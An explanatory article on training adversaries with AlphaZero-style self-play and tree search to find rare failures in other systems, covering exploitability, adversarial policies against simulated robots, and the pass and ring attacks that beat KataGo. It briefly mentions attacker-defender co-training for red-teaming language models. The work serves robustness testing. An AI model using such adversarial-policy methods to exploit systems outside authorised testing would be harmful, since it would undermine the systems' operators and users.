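# AlphaGo-Style Self-Play as a Way to Test Other Learning Systems

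## Self-play, tree search and the problem of rare failures

Self-play trains a program by having it play against copies of itself. DeepMind used it to build AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which play Go and chess better than any human. Researchers have since used the same kind of training to test other systems, by rewarding a program for making another system fail. The failure might be a lost game of Go, two simulated aircraft passing too close to each other, or a language model answering a request it should have refused.

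The target is the system to be tested, and the adversary is the learner that earns reward when the target fails. Several fields arrived at this arrangement separately, so each has its own names for the pair. Papers on Go call the target the victim. Engineers who test aircraft software and self-driving cars call it the system under test. In their field, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the adversary as whatever chooses the disturbances in the surroundings. A disturbance could be a gust of wind or a pedestrian stepping into the road. People who work on language models call the pair the defender and the attacker.

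### How a program learns from its own games

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. In the standard picture, set out in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an agent chooses actions, an environment responds, and training looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over the whole run. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. In Go, the only reward is for winning, at the end of the game, and it doesn't show which of a hundred or more moves decided the result.

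Game programs also look ahead. Twentieth-century chess programs searched through future moves and used a formula to score the positions they reached. They tried to consider every move, since a harmless-looking one can lead to a strong attack. Go has far too many positions for that. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) dates the workaround to 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) appeared. MCTS deliberately skips many sequences of moves and spends more effort on those that have looked good so far. It made Go programs much stronger, though still too weak to beat world champions.

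AlphaGo closed the gap by using two kinds of neural network, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The policy network proposes moves, which narrows the search to those worth examining. The value network estimates who is winning in a given position without playing the game out.

The rule that steers such a search is short. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the version in KataGo, an open-source Go program. Each search step starts at the current position and walks down the tree of possible continuations, and at every point it takes the move m with the highest score:

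score(m) = V(m) + 1.1 × P(m) × √N / (1 + n(m))

Here V(m) is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through m, P(m) is the probability that the policy network gives to m, n(m) is the number of times the search has already tried m (Go papers call these visits), and N is the total number of visits to all available moves. Scoring moves this way makes the search try unpromising moves, but only briefly unless they turn out well. Suppose that the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.5, an average evaluation of 0.55 and 60 visits, so it scores about 0.64. Move B has a probability of only 0.1 and an average of 0.50, but it has had just two visits, so it scores about 0.87 and gets the next visit. If B's average stays at 0.50, five more visits are enough to push its score just below A's, and the search goes back to A.

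AlphaZero turns this search into a teacher. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network that takes a board position and returns two things: a probability p(m) for each move and a number v, the expected result. The network begins with random weights. At each turn the program runs a tree search, and the visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, π(m), from which it draws its move. It does this for both sides. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

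(z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. The last term, where c is a small constant, keeps the weights from growing large. The updated network then guides the next round of searches. This loop improves the program because the search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so learning to imitate it makes the network stronger, which in turn improves the next search.

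The famous programs differ mostly in how much human help they had. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, trained first on games between people. It also used rollouts, which are fast random games played to the end to estimate who is winning. AlphaGo Zero used neither human games nor rollouts, and it merged AlphaGo's two networks into one. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that after three days of self-play, starting from random moves, the new program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero removed Go-specific features, such as the use of the board's symmetries, and also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, though it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

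AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. KataGo follows the same loop with far less computation. It trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, which Wu estimates is about a fiftieth of the computation used for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's earlier replication of AlphaZero. KataGo needs less partly because its network also learns to predict other things, such as the final score and which player ends up owning each point on the board. Errors in the ownership predictions show which regions the network misjudged, which a loss alone doesn't reveal. Wu also published the code and the trained networks, so anyone can run KataGo as often as they like, which makes it a convenient target.

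### Why random testing misses rare failures

The obvious way to test a system is to run it many times under ordinary conditions and count the failures. This works for common failures, but rare ones take a very large number of runs to rule out. If a system fails in a fraction r of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below r, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%, which is about 3/r. For a failure rate of one in a million, that means about three million runs with no failures. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

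Medicine has the same problem with side effects that never appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of 3" for drug safety. If none of n patients has had a side effect, the upper limit for its rate is 3/n. A side effect that never appears in a trial of 1,500 people could therefore still affect up to one person in 500.

For machines that operate at scale, acceptable failure rates are far lower than that. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles for reasonable confidence in the car, and by the 3/r rule about 300 million for 95% confidence. The researchers then trained five simulated humanoid agents to stand up without falling, and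 the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester drawing random starting poses would need over 300,000 episodes, more than were used in training. A team that tested for 30,000 episodes would see no falls about three times out of four.

Uesato and colleagues instead used a learned adversary. They trained a network on records of earlier versions of the agent, which fell often, to predict which starting poses lead to a fall. The adversary drew a batch of random poses, ran the agent only on the one the network rated most likely to cause a fall, and repeated this until the agent fell. This took a median of 33 episodes. On a simulated driving task, the adversary needed five episodes, against about 1,000 for random testing. The method works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to those of its predecessors. If the finished agent has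 a fault that the earlier versions never showed, the network has no data from which to learn it.

The mismatch in scale between testing and use is especially large for language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A fault that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but would appear about 1,000 times in a day of a billion queries.

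An ordinary test records only whether a model passes or fails, but a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it on another try. Jones and colleagues measure that chance for each query in a small test, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test queries and later ones come from the same source, and the simulated misusers in these experiments did not adapt to the model's replies.

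Three million clean runs put a limit on how high the failure rate can be, but only under the conditions that produced those runs. A mistake that is almost absent from ordinary play can still occur nearly every time an opponent steers towards it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an adversary that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though KataGo had played millions of games against itself and was far stronger than any human.

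A failure in a moving system is usually a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. Nothing much happens in most randomly sampled runs, so there is a case for borrowing methods from game programs. MCTS was developed for a similar problem, finding a few good lines of play among far too many to try, and it uses early results to choose where to search next. But a search that never meets a failure has no early results to use, because every run earns the same reward of zero. Uesato and colleagues got around this by using the weaker agents. Corso and colleagues describe the engineers' usual remedy, which is to measure how close each run came to disaster. For two aircraft, this can be the smallest distance between them, so that a near miss counts for more than a wide one.

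### Three things that "AlphaGo-style" can mean

The label is a loose one. People apply it to at least three kinds of testing, and each keeps only some of AlphaGo's parts.

The closest relative is an AlphaZero-type learner trained to beat a fixed opponent. Wang and colleagues kept the networks, the tree search and most of the training loop, but replaced one of the two players with a copy of KataGo with fixed weights. They call this victim-play, and it is not strictly self-play because only one side learns. The resulting adversary is so specialized that it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

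When engineers use the label, they mean tree search through a simulator. There may be no second player. The adversary chooses disturbances step by step, and the simulator computes how the target responds. The best-known method is adaptive stress testing (AST), which looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing (2018)* applied it to prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system. These methods do not require Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems (2020)* notes that earlier work had solved the same search problem both with MCTS and with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to pick the disturbances.

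In work on language models, "self-play" normally means co-training, in which the adversary and the target learn at the same time and each adapts to the other. OpenAI's *GPT-Red (2026)* uses the word for an attacker model that trains alongside a varied collection of defenders. This stretches the term, because the attacker is not playing a copy of itself. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models (2025)* is closer to the original sense, because one model alternates between the two roles. These methods keep AlphaGo's idea of an opponent that improves as the learner does, but the attacker writes text instead of searching a tree of moves as AlphaZero did.

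These uses also overlap. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker first trains against a frozen defender, much as Wang's adversary trained against a frozen KataGo, and co-training then starts from the result.

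## Training an adversary against a fixed target

When two players learn at the same time, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, so a strategy that wins now may later stop working. Freezing one player removes this difficulty. The frozen player's moves may still be partly random, but in any given situation the probability of each move stays the same. The learning player can therefore treat it as part of the environment, and the two-player game becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one agent.

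Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out this reduction. Let s be the current situation, a the adversary's action and b the target's action. The target picks b with probability τ(b | s), and the rules or physics of the game lead to the next situation s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). With τ fixed, the target's choices average out:

P_τ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b τ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

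Only the adversary's action remains on the left, and the same averaging gives its expected reward. A tester who knows the rules knows P but may not know τ, so the adversary still has to learn by playing. Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen target is also the realistic case. Engineers usually validate a safety-critical system and then leave it unchanged, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

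### Best responses and exploitability

Write u(α, τ) for the adversary's average payoff when it plays strategy α against a target that plays τ. In a zero-sum game the target receives exactly the opposite, −u(α, τ). A best response to τ is a strategy α that makes u(α, τ) as large as possible. The minimax value v* is the most that the adversary can guarantee itself against a perfect opponent, and the target's exploitability e(τ) is what a best response earns beyond that:

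v* = max_α min_τ u(α, τ)

e(τ) = max_α u(α, τ) − v*

Exploitability can't be negative, because the adversary can always fall back on perfect play, which earns at least v* against anyone.

Suppose that a target plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. An adversary that always plays paper wins 40% of its games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.1 per game, so paper is the best response. Since perfect play in rock-paper-scissors earns zero, the target's exploitability is 0.1. An adversary that has learned to play only rock would break even, and a tester who relied on it would report no weakness. Running more games would not correct this mistake, because they would only measure the result of playing rock more precisely.

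Training always has this limitation. It produces some strategy α̂, which may or may not be a best response, so

u(α̂, τ) − v* ≤ e(τ)

A trained adversary can prove that a target is at least this exploitable. It can't prove that the target is no worse.

Ordinary matches give a tester even less information. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which presents tools for testing poker programs, gives the example of a player that mixes rock, paper and scissors equally against one that always plays rock. They tie on average, although only the second can be exploited. Testing against a fixed set of opponents can also reward brittle programs that have merely learned those opponents' quirks, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns.

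In large games v* is usually unknown, and many games give the two sides different roles. Researchers therefore often add up the possible gains on both sides, a sum known as NashConv. Let π₁ and π₂ be the strategies in the two seats, π the pair of them, and u₁ and u₂ the payoffs:

NashConv(π) = [max_α u₁(α, π₂) − u₁(π)] + [max_β u₂(π₁, β) − u₂(π)]

The payoffs u₁(π) and u₂(π) cancel in a zero-sum game, leaving only the sum of the two best responses' payoffs. If the rock-heavy player above plays both sides, NashConv is 0.2 and the player's exploitability is half that, 0.1. The cancellation also means that a win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. If an adversary plays both sides equally often in a game without draws and wins a share w of its games, the target's average exploitability is at least 2w − 1. A win rate of 75% therefore means an average exploitability of at least 0.5, on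 a scale where 1 means the target loses every game.

A computer can find the exact best response in small games. It starts from the last decisions in the game, picks the adversary's best action at each, and carries the values back to the start, averaging over the target's moves. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that one such pass is enough when the opponent is fixed throughout the game, whereas solving a game for both players usually takes many rounds of adjustment. *NashDreamer* (2026) scores trained networks with this kind of calculation, querying the network at every decision point in the game and then working backwards through the whole tree.

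Exact calculation is feasible only for games that are small enough. These include two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of bets and there are about 10¹⁴ decision points, but not the no-limit version, with about 10¹⁶⁰, or Go, with about 10¹⁷⁰. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) released exact calculations for five large games and used them to score more than 7,000 training runs. In those runs, learning methods built specially for games with hidden information failed to outperform general-purpose ones. Calculations like these give testers more games in which to check a learned adversary against a known answer.

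### Simulated robots that fall over

Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries against simulated robots from a public collection of players for two-player physical games. Another team had trained these targets by self-play, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They could observe what the target did but had no access to its network. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

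In one game, *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The ordinary blocker from the collection won 47% of games, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes the same effect in a penalty shootout, where the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs while the striker dances sideways, waves an arm and falls down.

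To find out why this worked, the researchers hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the adversary's position in the runner's input with a typical starting position. The blindfolded runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary, even though the blindfold raised the ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw.

To test whether any strange opponent would have done as well as the adversary, the researchers tried one that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Each won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts. The researchers also recorded the activity inside the targets' networks. The adversary produced activity very unlike that of normal games, but random movement produced nearly as unusual activity and hardly ever won outside the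 shootout. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't explain the adversary's success, which came from finding particular unfamiliar positions that made the target fail.

Sumo was harder, because a wrestler that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents from the collection. The scoring helped the adversary a little, because the researchers counted a fall without contact as a loss, while under the original rules it was a tie. When four-legged robots replaced the humanoids, the adversary did much worse. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because it controls only 15 of the numbers that the target observes, instead of 24. With only two body types to compare, other explanations are hard to rule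 out, such as four legs being steadier than two.

The gap between 86% and 47% is the kind of measurement defined above. If the runner and its usual blocker had been playing best responses to each other, no other blocker could have won more than 47% of games against that runner. In two of the three sumo pairings, by contrast, ordinary opponents beat the target more often than the trained adversary did, so they gave the better lower bound.

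### Adding search

Gleave's adversaries react to each situation without looking ahead. In poker or Go a player gains a lot from search, and so can an adversary. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, combine AlphaZero's networks and tree search to train what they call an approximate best response. At each of its turns, the adversary does the following:

1. It lists the hidden facts that fit what it has seen, such as the cards the target might hold, and weights each by how likely the target was to act as it did with those cards.
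2. It draws one possibility at random according to the weights.
3. It walks down the tree of continuations. At its own turns it uses a scoring rule like the one in KataGo's search. At the target's turns it draws a move from the target's own move probabilities.
4. When it reaches a new position, a network estimates the result, or the rules supply it if the game is over. The search updates its averages and starts again from step 2.
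5. After a set number of repetitions, the adversary chooses a move using the visit counts. Training then adjusts the network to predict those counts and the final result, as in AlphaZero.

The weights in the first step follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose a target is equally likely to hold an ace or a queen, and raises 90% of the time with the ace and 30% with the queen. After a raise, the probability that it holds the ace is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Earlier searches of this kind did not draw from these probabilities, and even with unlimited time they would not converge to the exact best response. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so the first two steps are unnecessary.

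Listing every possible situation becomes impractical when too much is hidden. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the list with a network that learns to generate plausible hidden situations for the search to sample.

Step 3 needs the target's action probabilities for any position the search visits. A tester who can only see which action the target takes can query it many times, or train another network to imitate it. A poor imitation weakens the adversary but doesn't invalidate the result, because the final score comes from games against the real target. The larger obstacle may be computing power, since each experiment used about 128 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and four more for training.

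### Checking the method against known answers

Timbers and colleagues tested the method in games where they could calculate the exact best response. In Leduc poker, a six-card version of poker, the learned adversary earned 98% to 100% of what that response would earn against targets that played at random or followed a fixed habit, such as always raising. It earned about 95% to 99.9% against targets that roughly approximated perfect play in a card game of simultaneous bids and in the pursuit game Scotland Yard, played on smaller boards.

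No single adversary did best against every target. One target in two-player limit Texas hold'em was a player that always calls, matching every bet and never raising or folding. Bluffing this player is pointless, but an adversary can bet the maximum whenever it has the better hand. Against this target, the learned adversary recovered 97% of the true value, and a simple heuristic called local best response recovered 99%.

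Local best response does no learning. Li and colleagues explain that it tracks the cards the target may hold, looks only one action ahead, and values each action as if both players would check or call until the end of the hand. That assumption is crude for most opponents, but it describes this target exactly. Against a target that plays at random, the assumption is wrong and the order reverses, with the heuristic recovering about 65% and the learned adversary about 90%.

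A tester who had only the heuristic and didn't know the true answer would have taken that 65% for the target's full exploitability, because an adversary's own results don't show how much it has missed. Both adversaries faced the same random player, so the gap between 65% and 90% came entirely from the choice of adversary. The learned adversary also fell short against a player that always raises, recovering only 89%.

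Testers should first try a method on targets with known answers, including very simple ones, because success against complicated opponents doesn't guarantee success against an opponent that always raises. They should also run several different adversaries and keep the highest result, since every result is a lower bound and the highest is closest to the true value. Here, that is the heuristic's 99% for the player that always calls and the learned adversary's 90% for the random player.

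A learned adversary can also miss large weaknesses in a strong program. Timbers and colleagues tried their method on a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit Texas hold'em, a game in which nobody can calculate exactly how much the best possible adversary would win. Their adversary won 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). In earlier work, a heuristic called local best response won 0.52 to 0.76 from the original Slumbot when it could bet freely, but 3.76 to 4.02 when its designers made it check or call until the third round of betting. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. The learned adversary won about a third as much as the restricted heuristic, though the comparison is rough because the versions of Slumbot and the permitted bet sizes differed.

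Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a target that always folds with one that roughly approximated perfect play. Their exact exploitabilities were 1 and 1.01, but the second was harder for the adversary to learn to exploit. In chess, a tester might learn very little from the exact figure. If a program always replies in the same way and has one losing line, a best response can play that line and win every game. Almost any imperfect program could then get the worst possible score, so a tester learns more from how much work it took to find the line.

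### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time and used it against KataGo. Alongside the win rate, they track how much computation the adversary needs for training and play, which rules out the trivial attack of training KataGo for longer or letting it search more deeply. They also look for non-transitivity, a cycle in which the adversary beats the target, the target beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. A player that was simply stronger at Go would not produce such a cycle.

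In self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides because it plays both sides. Victim-play trains the adversary only on positions where it is the adversary's turn. If the adversary also learned from KataGo's moves, it would learn to imitate KataGo rather than to beat it.

The search has to change as well. A self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. Against a different opponent, the search can miss moves that the adversary should find. For example, a trap might win if the target overlooks it and lose otherwise, and the target might overlook it nine times in ten. If the adversary's own network would avoid the trap nine times in ten, the search estimates a 10% chance of winning and rejects the move, even though the real chance is 90%.

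Wang and colleagues therefore wrote Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS), which uses the ordinary scoring rule at the adversary's turns and a prediction of the target at the target's turns. They describe four ways to make the prediction:

| Version | How it predicts the target's move | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Draws a move from the target's policy network | One run of that network per prediction |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Does the same, but averages over rotated and reflected boards, as KataGo does | Up to 8 times as much per prediction |
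| A-MCTS-R | Runs a complete tree search on the target's behalf | Multiplies the adversary's cost by the target's number of visits |
| A-MCTS-VM | Draws from a copy of the target's network, retrained to predict its moves against this adversary | Same as S during play, plus the retraining; needs the target's weights |

The adversary was trained with A-MCTS-S, which perfectly predicts a target that plays without search but underestimates one that searches. Its averages leave out unfinished positions where the target is to move, and the adversary's training data omits the same positions. A-MCTS-S++ brought no improvement over A-MCTS-S in tests. A-MCTS-R models the target most faithfully, but against a target with 4,096 visits, every move takes about 4,096 times as much computation. A-MCTS-VM is a proposal for future work.

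A-MCTS-R's more faithful prediction sometimes makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary only on games against KataGo without search, then let KataGo use 8 visits. The adversary won 15% of games with A-MCTS-S and 88% with A-MCTS-R. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with A-MCTS-R. Their later adversary had trained against targets that search, and A-MCTS-R made no difference to its results at up to 128 visits, presumably because it had already learned much of what the more compute-intensive search would have found.

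All this requires gray-box access, meaning that the tester can run the target's network on any position but can't see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access, though Gleave's adversaries had less. Because the adversary can't start from the target's weights, Wang and colleagues started it from random ones. They saw an advantage in this, since training a copy of KataGo might just produce a better Go player, while starting from random weights encourages the adversary to explore odd strategies. The adversary's network was also much smaller than KataGo's, needing about 2% as much computation per position.

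An adversary that has just started training loses almost every game against KataGo, and if it loses every game, it learns nothing from the reward. KataGo's extra training targets, such as the ownership of each point, help because the network can learn them even from lost games. The adversary also follows a curriculum, in which it faces a weak version of KataGo first and moves on to a stronger one when it wins often enough.

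KataGo suits a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents because its developers publish networks from throughout its training. Wang and colleagues started their first adversary against a network from about a quarter of the way through that training. The adversary moved through six versions, all without search, advancing whenever its win rate passed 50%. The curriculum for their main adversary had 28 stages. It started with a much earlier and smaller network and reached the latest one at stage 11, still without search. Later stages gave the latest network from 2 to 131,072 search visits, mostly by doubling, and the adversary had to win 75% of games to advance.

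The late stages took a lot of computation because the target computes for so long before every move. Training the main adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games.

Timbers and colleagues also used a curriculum in Go. When they trained adversaries directly against two AlphaZero programs that searched 800 steps per move, the adversaries won about 20% of games against one program and 40% against the other. When they instead started with a single search step and raised the number in stages to 800, they report win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues cite different figures for the same experiment: 90% against a target without search and 65% at the full 800 steps. By either account, the curriculum made the same kind of program look much more exploitable.

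Wang's main adversary had to replace its strategy during the curriculum because different versions of KataGo had different weaknesses. Early in training, it beat the oldest network but did poorly against later ones. By the end, it could beat the latest network but did poorly against the oldest.

The adversary's starting weights matter too. In another run, Wang and colleagues started the adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, and trained it against a target with an added rule to stop it from passing too early. The adversary learned to exploit that rule, and lost to KataGo when the researchers removed the rule.

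## Weaknesses found in Go and chess programs

A program that wins more games can still be easier to exploit. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues tested two AlphaZero programs for Go. The first program's value network learned from final results, as in the original AlphaZero, and the second's learned from the program's own evaluations 25 steps later. The first program won only 23% of its games against the second, but the adversary beat the first in only about 20% of games and the second in about 40%. A developer who chose between the programs by their head-to-head results would have picked the one with the larger known weakness.

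Both figures are lower bounds, so a better adversary might reverse the order. These first adversaries missed a lot, since the curriculum of gradually deeper search raised the win rate to 65% or 90%, depending on the account.

AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits is unclear because DeepMind kept this copy private and it never played a person. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from its results against other programs. Their estimates ranged from roughly 300th in the world to slightly better than any human. The published paper reports no games against a chess program. Wang's team used KataGo, whose strength was not in doubt.

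### Winning by a premature pass

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules in these experiments, each side then counts its stones on the board and the empty points it alone surrounds. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

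When two people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them if play continued, and remove them before counting. Programs need an automatic rule. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains the rule that Wang's team used, which removes only stones that are certain to be dead whatever the players do. An empty region then counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones, so a few stray enemy stones can prevent a player from scoring a whole region.

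Wang's first adversary, the pass-adversary, secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few stones there that a human would have called dead. KataGo had time to capture them but passed instead, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The adversary scored its corner, but neither player scored the empty points around the stray stones, so the adversary won. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. The pass-adversary won 99.9% of its games against this version, and its training used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

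In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 135 points. KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

Some much cruder attacks also beat KataGo occasionally. A script that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White when KataGo didn't search, mostly because White gets 6.5 extra points. The pass-adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, but could no longer win once KataGo used 32 visits per move.

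Some Go players objected that this was only a trick of the scoring rule, because KataGo would have won the same games under human rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the rules it was playing by at least as often as on any others. Its network also receives the rules as an input, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play, so its prediction of a 135-point win was a real error. The fault made no difference in games against people, which helps explain why nobody had noticed it.

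The researchers then blocked the trick by changing KataGo's code so that it could not pass until its only legal moves were inside territory that was already safe. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search, and it won all 1,000 games against the pass-adversary. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

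The patch introduced a new, smaller fault. In a standoff called seki, whichever side moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The patched KataGo sometimes has to move there because it isn't allowed to pass. In one example, this turned a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5.

### Capturing a ring

The second adversary, the cyclic-adversary, won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. It let KataGo form the ring around a small group of its own that looked dead, then surrounded the ring from outside, gradually enough that KataGo didn't respond.

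The target was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating when the team ran its main experiments in 2022, before KataGo's developer began retraining it on such positions. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
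| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did as well against the original program as against the patched one, so it was not exploiting the patch. It also did not depend on a weak opponent. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at around 128 visits, and at ten million visits it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The 72% win rate is imprecise because it comes from only 50 games (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%), but even at the low end the adversary wins more often than it loses.

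Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, analysed a typical game against the patched KataGo at 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own chances passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started a small group as bait. At move 74, it began to surround the stones that KataGo had placed around this group, and finishing this took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved these stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

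In most of the games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often fell sharply only one move before it. The adversary gave up so much of the board to set the trap that it lost heavily when the trap failed. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's collection of game records, includes ten games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

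Search only partly protects KataGo because it uses the same network to evaluate positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, search detects the danger only in lines that reach the capture. The more moves between KataGo's last chance to escape and the capture, the more visits search may need to find such a line.

The team took ten positions where KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight. The final adversary had trained against much deeper search, and it set longer traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves separated KataGo's last chance to win from the capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 games from the earlier setting. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at one million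 visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

The ring attack appeared late in training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by luring it into building a large group with few liberties, usually not a ring, and surrounding that group with single stones that KataGo could have captured. This method won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary switched to the ring attack at around 270 million steps, but still struggled against search until nearly 500 million of the 545 million total steps. A tester who had stopped at 300 million steps could easily have concluded that search protected KataGo.

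### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the same liberties more than once when a group forms a ring. Information about a group passes through the network from one part of the group to the next. In a ring it can travel all the way round, and the network may not detect that it has returned to stones already counted. For example, a ring with five liberties might look as safe as an ordinary group with ten or fifteen. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play would have done little to correct the mistake.

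Results on smaller boards suggest that the ring itself matters. The cyclic-adversary built rings only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, and it won only on those boards.

To look for the fault inside the network, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and had a gap in the other. The same side was winning in both positions and the best move was the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

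The researchers then compared the network's activity on the two positions, layer by layer. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each channel is a map of numbers covering the board) differed sharply across the entire board. No earlier layer had a comparable difference. When the researchers made a similar change to a ring that already had a gap, these channels no longer stood out. The same channels also differed between this network and a later one that had trained on ring positions.

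This links the channels to rings but doesn't show that the channels cause the error. The later network began to differ clearly from the original at around layer 21, so the channels in layer 26 may only be passing on a mistake from an earlier layer. The experiment also used only a handful of positions, and the researchers didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. Wu's explanation fits these results, but the experiment didn't test whether the network counts liberties twice.

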